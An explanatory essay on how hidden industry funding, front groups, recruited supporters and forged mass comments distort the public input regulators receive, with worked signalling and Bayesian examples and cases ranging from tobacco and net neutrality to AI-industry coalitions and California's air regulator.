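# How industry-funded persuasion campaigns could distort public input into AI governance

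## What governments learn from the public and how hidden funding changes it

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air regulator voted 7-5 against new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, after more than 20,000 emails arrived opposing the plan. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a consultant organised the emails through a company called CiviClick and has not said who paid. It also reports that three of the five supposed senders who answered the agency's query knew nothing about the messages.

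Officials never meet most of the people they write rules for, so they look for evidence of what those people want. They find it in public input, which consists of comments on draft rules, letters, petitions, polls, testimony by groups, and votes. An industry-funded campaign is organised persuasion that companies, their executives or their investors pay for, openly or in secret. Much of this is ordinary politics. Astroturfing is presenting a sponsored campaign as the spontaneous action of independent citizens or groups. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, credit the word to Lloyd Bentsen, a senator from Texas, who named artificial "grassroots" campaigns after a brand of synthetic grass. Tobacco, energy and telecoms companies developed most of the known techniques. AI companies and their backers now pay for their own campaigns, some for stricter rules on AI and some against.

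### What officials read into public input

In the United States, most federal rules go through notice and comment: an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments and must consider them. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a report from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, explains that courts expect the agency to answer any comment that raises a significant issue. Formally, then, a comment counts for the facts or arguments it contains, and one engineer who finds an error in the proposed rule can matter more than a thousand people who dislike it.

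Few comments are like that. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) say that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests file enormous submissions, apparently to fill the record for later lawsuits. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI and kept 2,664 after removing short, duplicate and unreadable ones. At equal length, comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses, and those from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. At least in this channel, that finding fits poorly with the common worry that companies achieve regulatory capture (the bending of regulation towards the industry's interests and away from the public's) by citing more evidence than everyone else.

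ACUS expressly left open whether an agency should also count how many people take each side. Sheer volume may still affect the agency indirectly, because a pressure campaign can influence the elected officials who oversee it. *Policy Influence* treats this route as a separate mechanism.

Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior congressional staff for *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* and found that offices log calls, emails and letters in a database, sort them by topic and side, and check the tally before a vote. Offices rarely poll their constituents on policy, partly because they cannot afford to. In a survey experiment, the team also asked 101 senior staff to imagine receiving 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill. The letters had similar or different wording and came from people who called themselves constituents, employees of a large local company, or members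 of a citizens' group. On a four-point scale, the likelihood that staff would mention the letters to their boss rose from 2.1 for two letters to 3.0 for 20 and 3.4 for 200. Staff also thought 20 letters more representative of the district than two, but increasing the number to 200 made no clear difference.

Similar wording in the letters lowered that likelihood rating by about half a point. Staff seem to take it as a sign that the writers made little effort, and in interviews they described visits, phone calls and questions at town halls as better evidence that people care. Staff also rated letters from employees as more representative (2.6) than letters from ordinary constituents (2.2) or group members (1.9), a finding relevant to companies with many employees.

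Polls and votes reach people who would never write in. A good poll measures how many people hold a view better than how strongly they hold it, and the polls that congressional staff see often come from interest groups. A vote pools information that no single voter has. Lohmann (1994), in *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action*, showed that campaigning before a vote can help voters avoid mistakes but can also add noise to the result. Groups that testify offer officials a shortcut, since one witness claims to speak for thousands. Henderson and colleagues found that staff often ask groups for this input when the public is silent.

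Much of what officials get wrong about the public can be explained without hidden campaigns. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) used the same staff survey to compare what staff believed about their districts with estimates from large opinion surveys. About 91% of staff underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Staff who had more contact with business and conservative groups made larger errors. The percentages are rough because fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and the link between group contact and larger errors is a correlation.

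### False quantity, false source and misled opinion

A sponsor can interfere with this evidence in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

False quantity makes a view look more widespread or more strongly felt than it is. The crudest form is the falsely attributed comment, filed in the name of someone who did not write or authorise it. By contrast, a mass comment campaign, in which one sponsor organises many identical or similar submissions, can reflect real opinion. If ten thousand people read a form letter, agree with it and sign it, ten thousand people hold that view, and the official errs only by treating the letters as unprompted. ACUS said that it saw no problem in mass participation as such, and an essay from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take such comments more seriously as expressions of public preference.

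A false source misstates who is speaking without changing the apparent number of speakers. A front group appears independent but is funded or directed by a sponsor it does not plainly name. A recruited supporter is a real person whom a paid campaign found and prompted to write, and the letter is misleading when it hides the prompting. Astroturfing obscures what *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) calls the "who" and the "why" of a message, and both affect what a reader should conclude. An official has reason to believe a nurse's comment about conditions on a ward because a nurse wrote it. If a trade association wrote it, the facts may still be right, but the official no longer has that reason to believe them.

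Another problem is misled opinion, where people write genuine letters and believe what they say, but a misleading or one-sided message produced the belief. *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (2025) models this formally. Lobbyists pay to send individuals in a social network signals that support whichever of two views of the world the lobbyist favours, and the individuals update their beliefs and influence each other. The lobbyists in the model never contact an official. A poll taken afterwards would record sincere answers that the lobbyists' spending had already influenced.

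Misled opinion is the hardest of the three to call a distortion, because nobody can observe what people would have thought after a fair hearing. A forged comment can be checked by asking the named person, and a front group by tracing its funding. Nearly all political argument is one-sided, and a citizen who changes sides after hearing a one-sided argument has still made up their own mind. The California case presents some of this difficulty. The consultant said the campaign existed to "educate" residents about costs the agency had failed to explain, while officials objected that some opponents were calling the rule a mandate when people could have gone on buying gas appliances. Someone who wrote in because they believed the rule would ban their furnace was misinformed, but their email would have looked much like one from someone who correctly understood that the fee would raise the furnace's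 price.

Open lobbying falls outside all three. A company that files a comment under its own name, or sends its chief executive to a hearing, may get its way more often than it should, but officials know whose interests the company represents and can allow for that. Honest persuasion of the public also falls outside them, provided that the claims are true and the audience can see who is paying. Hidden funding matters even when every claim is true, because the audience cannot discount claims it does not know come from an interested party. The false source then deceives citizens directly and officials only through them.

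### Why a letter carries information

Officials know that anyone can easily claim to care about a bill. A letter is better evidence because it takes an evening to write, and people who don't care much won't make the effort. Lyon and Maxwell built their model of astroturf lobbying on this idea.

The model has an official, an interest group and a company. The official must choose how strict a rule to impose on a project whose harm to the community is either low or high, and thinks the two equally likely. The official's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen rule and the right one for the actual harm. The group knows the true level of harm, which may include how local people feel, but always wants a rule somewhat weaker than the official's ideal. The company wants the weakest rule it can get, whatever the harm, so the official learns nothing from the company's own arguments, which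 would be the same in either case.

The group's lobbying would also tell the official nothing if it were free and the group were biased enough. It is informative because it costs money. Suppose (the numbers are illustrative, not Lyon and Maxwell's) that the right rule is 0 when harm is low and 10 when it is high, and that the group always wants a rule 6 points lower than the right one. The official takes lobbying as a sign of low harm and silence as a sign of high harm.

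- When harm is low, the group would like −6. Silence brings a rule of 10 and a loss of 16², or 256; lobbying brings a rule of 0 and a loss of 36. Speaking up is worth 220.
- When harm is high, the group would like 4. Silence brings 10 and a loss of 36; a false plea brings 0 and a loss of 16. Lying is worth only 20.

If lobbying costs between 20 and 220, the group lobbies when harm is low but not when it is high, so the official can believe the group even though everyone knows it is biased.

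If the company learns that harm is high, it can secretly offer the group money to lobby for a weaker rule. When lobbying costs 50, the group would lose 30 by making a false plea, so a payment of a little over 30 makes it worthwhile. The company doesn't have to pay the full 50 because the group also gains from the weaker rule. An official who suspects nothing then sets the rule at 0 when it should be 10.

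Lyon and Maxwell's official knows that companies secretly pay the group to lobby. Because the group lobbies in every case, the official learns nothing from it and falls back on the "average policy", here a rule of 5, which is too weak for harmful projects and too strict for harmless ones. The official can audit some of the lobbying to look for secret payments, but auditing costs money, and the expense of stopping the practice altogether can outweigh the harm of tolerating it. Compulsory disclosure of the payments would make the lobbying informative again, and in the model the official always gains from it. But Lyon and Maxwell doubt that disclosure would solve the problem, because a company that does not yet know how harmful its project is can still openly pay a group to lobby always or never (they call this the "bear hug"), or make voluntary improvements just large enough that the group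 no longer bothers to lobby.

The model is about one group's decision to speak, but the same reasoning applies to letters from the public, and public relations firms understand it well. Lyon and Maxwell quote the head of one such firm describing how his staff phone people, offer to write their letters for them, copy the text out by hand on "little kitty cat stationery" for an elderly woman, and vary the stamps and envelopes. The staff do this to imitate the signs that a reader uses to tell whether a letter took its sender any effort.

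### A flood of mail, in numbers

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that constituents oppose a bill. A flood of mail has a 60% chance of arriving if they do oppose it and a 10% chance if they don't, because a noisy minority can still produce one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, a flood should raise the official's estimate to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 86%.

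Then a sponsor begins to run hidden campaigns, which produce a flood in half of the cases that would otherwise have had none. The probability of a flood rises to 0.8 when constituents oppose the bill and to 0.55 when they do not. The correct belief after a flood is now 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.55), or 59%, hardly better than the coin toss the official began with. Over 1,000 such bills the cases fall out like this:

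| | Genuine flood | Flood from the hidden campaign | No flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents oppose the bill | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Constituents do not oppose it | 50 | 225 | 225 |
| Share of cases with real opposition | 86% | 31% | 31% |

A flood of comments from an industry-funded campaign gives officials no more information about public opinion than silence would. When the funding is hidden, officials cannot distinguish these comments from ones that people sent on their own.

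Suppose the official drops any bill that seems at least 80% likely to face real opposition. Before the hidden campaigns, the official dropped 350 bills, 50 of them by mistake. An official who doesn't know about the campaigns still takes every flood of letters to mean an 86% chance of real opposition, and so drops 675 bills, 275 of which had no majority against them. An official who knows about the campaigns puts the chance at 59% for every flood and drops no bills, so the letters from constituents behind the 300 genuine floods have no effect.

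It is rational for an official who knows about hidden funding to discount public input. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a leader who discounts protests by subtracting the extremists who would turn out regardless, and who shifts policy only if enough moderates seem to remain. But the leader adjusts only the total and cannot tell which protesters are sincere. Congress already discounts form emails heavily. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how congressional offices work, estimates that they make up 70% to 90% of the messages lawmakers receive from constituents. Only 3% of the staff it surveyed said that mass email has "a lot" of influence on an undecided lawmaker, though most of those emails presumably come from people who agree with what they signed.

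The example overstates the problem in one respect, because it assumes the sponsor can generate a flood of letters as easily among contented constituents as among angry ones. Real campaigns have to find people willing to sign, which is easier where people already object. If the hidden campaign succeeded in 70% of the otherwise quiet cases with real opposition and in only 30% of those without, a flood would justify 70% confidence that the opposition was real. How much officials can learn from a sponsored letter therefore depends on how the sponsor got the signature, since a sponsor can forge one without finding anyone willing to sign.

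## Front groups and recruited supporters

Recruiting real signatories takes longer than forging names, but it is usually legal and much harder to discredit. The method has changed little since the 1990s. A sponsor hires a consultancy, which sets up a group with a civic name. Staff find likely sympathisers and give them talking points and a place to use them. Their names then go to lawmakers.

### How the National Smokers Alliance recruited

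By the early 1990s, American cities and states were banning smoking in workplaces and restaurants. Philip Morris, the country's largest cigarette maker, was badly placed to object because any legislator could guess its position and motive. In 1993 it provided the initial funding for the National Smokers Alliance and had Burson-Marsteller, a large public relations firm, organise it. The group's name mentioned smokers but no company, and Thomas Humber, a Burson-Marsteller executive, became its president.

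The alliance then had to recruit smokers. *Toxic Sludge Is Good for You* (1995), a book by John Stauber and Sheldon Rampton that is hostile to the public relations industry, lists full-page newspaper advertisements, telemarketing, free phone numbers and paid canvassers as its methods. Canvassers worked in bars and bowling alleys, where they could expect to meet smokers who wanted to keep smoking indoors. A consultant today can instead buy voter files and consumer data, and use an advertising platform to look for people who resemble those who have already signed up.

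The alliance sent new members newsletters about the rules that threatened them, along with prewritten letters to send to federal agencies. When lobbying politicians, it could also point to its membership, which it claimed was about three million. Roughly 48 million American adults smoked at the time, so even by its own count it had signed up only about one smoker in sixteen. Dues brought in very little of its income. The members could still be real people, but joining cost them almost nothing, so their membership doesn't show that they cared much about the group.

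The alliance's record was mixed. When California extended its smoking ban to bars in 1998, the group campaigned hard to overturn the ban but failed. The alliance closed the following year.

### Who hires the consultants

In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker studied the firms that run such campaigns, using interviews, a survey of consultants, and public records. He found about 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, on the firms' client lists. Companies tend to hire these firms when facing regulation, protest or other public controversy. Trade associations hire them too, as do some advocacy groups, which use them for organising that their own members might once have done.

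Walker also found that consultants first approach people who already take part in politics, because they want results for the client at the lowest cost. An official who receives letters from a paid campaign may therefore be hearing more from the sort of people who were already likely to write.

Walker concludes that campaigns often fail when they hide the sponsor, invent support or lean heavily on rewards for taking part, because opponents and reporters find out and attention shifts to the deception. Campaigns do better when the sponsor is open and the recruits have a stake of their own. This evidence is limited because researchers can only study deceptions that somebody exposed, so it would miss a hidden campaign that worked and stayed hidden.

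### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, had co-sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure on the issue, and OpenAI proposed a rival one.

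OpenAI and Common Sense Media openly merged their measures on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) named OpenAI in the headline of its announcement and credited itself with writing the combined text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure would have made companies check users' ages, submit to independent safety audits, give parents controls, and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that the partnership appealed to the company because Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. Anyone who read the coverage could take OpenAI's interest into account.

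On 8 January, three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The *San Francisco Standard* investigated the coalition that spring and found that OpenAI supplied all of its money. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), a scathing post on a software company's blog, gives the most detailed retelling of the *Standard*'s findings.

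In February the coalition's consultants wrote to child-safety groups about a ballot measure "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required small print on an attached flyer. By March the consultants had stopped promoting the ballot measure and were asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety", without the small print naming OpenAI. The coalition's homepage and member list didn't name OpenAI either.

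The coalition had fourteen member organisations when it launched publicly on 17 March. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and another first heard of it when the *Standard* called. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had found out earlier and declined to join. *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that he told the *Standard* he did not want OpenAI writing its own rules for dealing with children. The emails had also presented certain state legislators' offices as collaborators. Zukas reports that those legislators denied having spoken to the coalition about any bill, and that one office did not know who its members were. The consultants were using the legislators' names to attract charities, and a list of charities could in turn help attract legislators.

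Yet OpenAI's role was on the public record. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign form that the company's Ann O'Leary signed on 22 January, includes "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's full name. The local television station NBC Bay Area also reported the connection, in the summary that accompanies the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. It said the company was "joining forces with" the coalition, which somewhat misleadingly suggests that the coalition existed before OpenAI became involved.

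OpenAI told the state who was paying, so headlines about "secret" funding go too far. But it left that out when it emailed charities asking them to lend their names, and a busy charity does not search state campaign filings before answering an email about child safety. Tom Lyon, who built the model of astroturf lobbying described earlier with John Maxwell, reviewed the coalition's website for the *Standard* and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". That description seems right for the emails and the website.

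Gizmodo asked OpenAI about its role but had received no answer by publication. On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), in which it asks groups campaigning on AI to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid "tactics like astroturfing", and promises to make its own case "directly, transparently, and in our own name". The statement is mostly about the super PAC that OpenAI's president supports and does not mention the coalition. OpenAI also wrote that it had made no donations to "political candidates or campaigns", which is hard to reconcile with funding a ballot committee unless "campaigns" means only candidates' campaigns.

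Gizmodo and Zukas both suggest another motive, because the measure required age checks and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also has a company that sells identity checks. Neither offers evidence that this drove the campaign. Even without that business, OpenAI had enough reason to want to influence rules for ChatGPT.

The ballot measure never went to voters. Early in the year, two groups that work on technology law in California wrote to lawmakers about it. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports their complaint that the measure covered only "severe harms" and so left out much of the emotional distress a chatbot can cause. One of their leaders added that if voters passed it, the legislature would need a two-thirds majority to change it. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a wider group in asking OpenAI to withdraw the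 measure, which EPIC argued limited families' ability to sue. OpenAI turned to the legislature instead. By the end of the month, Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) had praised three legislators for a new proposal.

Those three authored Senate Bill 1119. In a letter of 28 August, OpenAI (2026) told the governor that it strongly supported the bill, and mentioned its own "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) explains that chatbot companies can face legal liability under the law if they fail to act on threats of self-harm, so the critics of the ballot measure largely got what they wanted on that point.

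It is unclear what the coalition contributed. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI negotiating directly with the bill's authors. A company spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Companies with such access hardly needed fourteen charities to reach legislators, although a list of charities might still have made it easier for a legislator to agree with them.

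### Build American AI's supporter list

Build American AI recruits individual supporters and pays social media influencers. It is a dark-money group, meaning a US nonprofit that can spend on politics without naming its donors. Its known backer is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money but must disclose its donors) funded by AI investors and executives. Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to federal records.

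In early 2026 the group claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, and the leaders of Leading the Future later put the number close to a million. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google's and Meta's advertising records to examine where the names came from. By the beginning of March the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements that asked people for their contact details, which drew 10 to 12 million views. These advertisements appear to be the main source of the names. If they produced nearly all of the first half-million, each name cost a little over a dollar.

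Lyon and Maxwell's point about costly lobbying applies here, because the sponsor bore nearly all of the cost and each supporter spent a few seconds filling in a form. A list like this is poor evidence of how strongly anyone feels, though it is reasonable evidence of how much the group spent on advertising.

It is also unclear what the supporters support. Some advertisements invited people to help America "beat China" or to keep AI jobs at home. One said "Congress must act now", and another asked people to back President Trump's call for a national standard. Transformer could find no details from the group or its affiliates of what that standard should contain, and notes that they had supported efforts to overturn state AI laws. Blocking or overriding state laws with a federal law on the same subject is called preemption, and it can come with strict federal rules or with hardly any. The same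 advertisement could therefore have attracted both people who want Congress to be tough on AI companies and people who want it to stop California from doing so. The group was clearer in the letter it drafted for supporters to send to legislators, which it used to ask them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Other advertisements openly attacked "state-by-state AI rules", so some of the people who signed up had a fair idea of the cause.

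A list of supporters can be useful to an industry even if most of them are only lightly committed. Transformer compares such a list with Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Stand With Crypto graded candidates on their views, organised local chapters whose members wrote to and called their representatives, and took supporters to the Capitol. Few of its "advocates" became serious organisers, but the group let the industry present its demands as those of the "crypto voter", while critics saw them as the demands of a few executives. Politicians found the industry's argument harder to dismiss when it seemed to come from constituents. Journalists who doubted that there were many such voters had to report the group's figures alongside their own.

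Brad Carson dismissed Build American AI's list as "vaporware", software that a company announces but never delivers. Carson co-leads Public First Action, an opposing group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, and its own messaging is also open to criticism. The group describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone who hears the slogan without the donor's name also lacks a fact they might want. Unlike the list, though, the slogan makes no claim about how many people agree with it.

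The charities in California had reputations to protect and directors who read the news. They could resign, and when two of the charities did, their departure sent a public signal. A person who typed an email address into a form in February has probably forgotten doing so. If they later learn who paid for the advertisement and object, they may unsubscribe, but legislators will never hear about it.

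### Do recruits mean what they sign?

Sponsors can fairly reply to much of this criticism that the people they recruit often hold the views they sign. Many smokers, for example, did want to smoke in bars. Most people don't know a consultation is open until someone tells them, and unions, churches and environmental groups regularly alert their members and supply draft letters. An official who discarded every prompted letter would hear mostly from people with the time and training to follow legislation on their own, including many lobbyists.

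This is often a sufficient defence against the charge of forgery, but it does not show that the recruits resemble the public. In an invented example, a district has 500,000 adults, of whom 50,000 want weaker rules on AI, 300,000 want stricter ones and the rest have no opinion. A sponsor uses consumer data to find half of the people who want weaker rules and persuades 4% of those it finds, or 1,000 people, to write. Nobody organises the people who want stricter rules, and one in 10,000 of them, or 30 people, writes unprompted.

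| | Want weaker rules | Want stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the district | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Adults the sponsor contacts | 25,000 | 0 |
| Letters that arrive | 1,000 | 30 |

The representative's office receives 1,000 letters for weaker rules and 30 for stricter ones, although the district prefers stricter rules by six to one. Every letter is sincere, but the count misleads the office because it sees who wrote and doesn't know whom the sponsor asked to write. If a safety group had the money and its opponents did not, the count would be skewed toward stricter rules instead, and it would be less lopsided if both sides recruited equally hard.

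People can also agree with a text and object to how it is used. The California coalition circulated principles about protecting children, and the two organisations that resigned presumably still believed in that goal, but they did not want to lend their names to OpenAI. An endorsement from a children's charity is valuable because people assume that the charity has looked into the matter and has no stake in the company's success. A sponsor who hides the company's role therefore gets more from the charity than it agreed to give, even if the charity sincerely believes in the principles.

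The defence can be tested in any particular case, most simply by asking the signers, as the Southern California air regulator did. It received five replies, which were too few to estimate a rate, and people who feel wronged may be more likely to answer. With a list of a million names, replies from a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share who stand by their signature to within about five percentage points, provided that the people who didn't reply resembled those who did. Besides asking people whether they signed, it would also help to ask what they think the policy would do, and whether they would sign again after hearing who paid for the campaign and what the other side says.

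The California coalition went through a rough version of that last test by accident when the *Standard*'s inquiries made OpenAI's role widely known. Two of its fourteen members then left. Some of the twelve who stayed may have known all along, and others may have thought that good rules were worth having whoever paid for the campaign. Their staying is modest evidence in the coalition's favour, though it would be better evidence if the coalition had told all fourteen about OpenAI's role before they joined.

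A sponsor could run a cleaner test of whether supporters know what they are joining, at little expense. Advertising platforms let a client show different versions of an advertisement to randomly chosen groups and compare the responses. Build American AI could compare its appeal to "beat China" with a version that names its main funder and says that the group wants Congress to override state AI laws. If the plainer version drew nearly as many sign-ups, critics would have to concede that the supporters knew what they were joining. If sign-ups fell by two-thirds, most of the list could not be counted as evidence of support for preemption. The two versions should be equally lively, because a duller advertisement attracts fewer people whatever it discloses.

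Officials can also look at what supporters do later. Paying dues, attending a meeting or writing in their own words takes money or effort, and a recruit who does these things after the advertisements stop is hard to dismiss as a product of the campaign. Most supporters of any cause do very little, however, so inactivity does not prove that the people on a list disagree with the cause. To learn how common a view is, an official needs an independent poll of the whole district, because checking the list cannot show this.

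The sponsor holds nearly all of the evidence for these tests. A legislator who is shown a million names can ask what the advertisements said, how many people saw them, who paid for them, and whether legislative staff may contact a few hundred of the signers at random. A campaign with sincere supporters has little to lose by answering these questions and allowing the contact.

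## Mass comments to regulators

A campaign can turn a list of supporters into public input by sending officials messages in those people's names. Regulators are a tempting target because few people follow draft rules on furnaces or broadband, so an agency may be used to getting almost no mail. Southern California's air regulator normally received only a handful of comments on an agenda item, according to Government Technology. A few thousand emails can make such a rule look widely opposed.

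### How one sponsor becomes thousands of senders

Sponsors have to decide how much work to leave to the supposed senders. The organisers of the Southern California campaign say they asked real people to send emails. Their account comes from *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored Campaigns and Elections interview with the consultant Matt Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, so it is partly an advertisement. Klink says he needed "real emails from real voters" on a highly technical rule, and that CiviClick guaranteed its results in advance. The company replaced the agency's language about pollutants with a message about household bills. It then contacted more than half a million people from its own database, and over 20,000 messages reached the agency.

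That would be a response rate of about 4% if everyone wrote once, but the campaign had two rounds. Partway through, the agency amended its proposal, and staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. Klink ran the campaign again and got three times as many emails. If the 20,000 emails include both rounds, the first brought in roughly 5,000 and the second 15,000. Anyone who wrote in both rounds would be counted twice, so the emails could have come from as few as 15,000 people even if every email was genuine.

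Clevinger adds that CiviClick used personalised messages, whereas most platforms use standard form letters. A sponsor has good reason to pay for personalised messages, because the congressional staff whom Henderson and colleagues surveyed gave less attention to letters with similar wording.

When the European Commission consulted the public on tobacco rules in 2026, Philip Morris International offered its customers an online tool that wrote their replies for them. National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), a French campaign group's summary of an investigation by Dutch journalists, describes how the tool asked people a few questions and then produced a first-person reply for them to submit. It offered eleven "important aspects" to choose from, only one of which favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases it added arguments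 that the user had not selected. The journalists judged that AI had written 22,500 of the 65,000 or so replies they analysed, and they traced most of those to the Philip Morris tool, which named the company only in small print. Real people submitted these replies, but the wording reflects the options the company gave them at least as much as their own opinions.

In both campaigns, a person still had to act. A vendor who has guaranteed a number of comments, or who earns a fee for each, loses money whenever people ignore the appeal. The vendor can avoid this loss by forging the missing comments, and the client may never find out.

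### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and apps, or charging companies more for faster service. The docket, the public file for the proposal, received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found after a long investigation that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

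The broadband industry had paid for almost half of the fake comments through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast. According to Common Dreams (2021), the campaign cost $4.2 million and generated 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal. It also sent half a million letters to Congress, so each comment or letter cost a little under 50 cents.

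Broadband for America hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them to marketers. They were supposed to attract people to their websites with gift cards and sweepstakes entries, then invite them to join the campaign. Even if done honestly, this would have produced weak evidence of public opinion, because the visitors came for the prizes. But nearly all of the lead generators skipped the invitation and made up the responses. As far as investigators could establish, Broadband for America did not ask anyone to forge comments. The lead generators already had the names and addresses of real people, so the fake comments would look authentic to anyone who checked them against a directory.

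The Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC* notes that the 18 million fake comments included some for and some against net neutrality. The attorney general's office traced more than 7.7 million of those supporting the rules to a single college student, who used software to file them under invented names. No company paid for these. The student spent almost nothing to match the output of a multimillion-dollar industry campaign, so the number of fake comments is a poor guide to how much money is behind them.

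The two sets of fake comments roughly cancelled each other out in the total, but together they outnumbered the genuine comments by more than four to one. A tally of the docket by side would therefore have mainly reflected how many fakes were filed for each side. The FCC repealed the rules that December, and the investigation found that the industry's comments had given it "cover" for doing so.

The penalties came more than three years later and fell on the vendors. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports that the attorney general secured $4.4 million from Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media. In 2023 three more vendors agreed to pay a combined $615,000. The broadband companies paid no penalties, because investigators did not find that they had known about the fabrication. A sponsor that works through a chain of consultants, brokers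 and lead generators can truthfully say that it never saw a forged comment. It also has little reason to check, since checking could only reduce the number of comments it gets and make it aware of forgeries.

### California's air regulators

The emails to the South Coast Air Quality Management District, Southern California's air regulator, came under suspicion much sooner, but nobody has established how many were false. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 people and only five answered. Three denied writing, and two confirmed that they had sent a message.

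Even if those five were a random sample of all the senders, the true share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A more cautious estimate assumes that everyone who ignored the agency had really written. Three false emails among 172 would then mean about 350 among 20,000, if the agency chose the names at random. The campaign could therefore have been mostly genuine, with a few hundred forgeries, or mostly forged.

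Staff also noticed that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted, and that several emails came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address could be innocent, since a platform that sends mail for its users might well use one address for all of them, but the three denials are harder to explain. CiviClick also faced questions in North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents named on them had not sent them.

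CiviClick advertises AI tools for writing messages, and early coverage suggested that the company had used them here. Clevinger denies it. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial, but he offered no direct evidence against it. For the regulator, whether AI wrote the emails matters less than whether residents approved the ones sent in their names. A forged email misleads the board even if a person wrote it, and a resident who approves an AI-written email has still expressed a view.

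Klink described the campaign's importance differently to different audiences. In the sponsored interview, aimed at people who might hire such firms, he said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". When reporters asked about the emails, he called them part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments, nearly 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor had opposed the rules.

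That larger effort was real, though some of its letters also came from a single author. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* (2025), published shortly before the vote, draws on emails between city officials and the Southern California Gas Company. Company employees urged mayors and council members to write, testify and pass resolutions against the rules, and sent at least one of them a sample letter. A consultant for BizFed, a business group, drafted another letter, which several city governments copied onto their own letterhead. The board then received almost identical letters from different public bodies. These letters were more honest than a forged email because the people who signed them were real officials who had agreed to do so, but a board member would have been wrong to count them as independent judgements by several cities.

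The campaign may have had more effect before the vote than on the vote itself. The October 2024 draft would have required every newly installed furnace and water heater to emit no nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, with later deadlines for existing buildings. After months of opposition, staff replaced the requirement with fees on gas models and sales targets for manufacturers, starting at 30% in 2027 and rising to 90% by 2036. The revised version was expected to cut pollution by 6 tons a day instead of 10. The agency said it made the changes in response to concerns about cost, technology and consumer choice.

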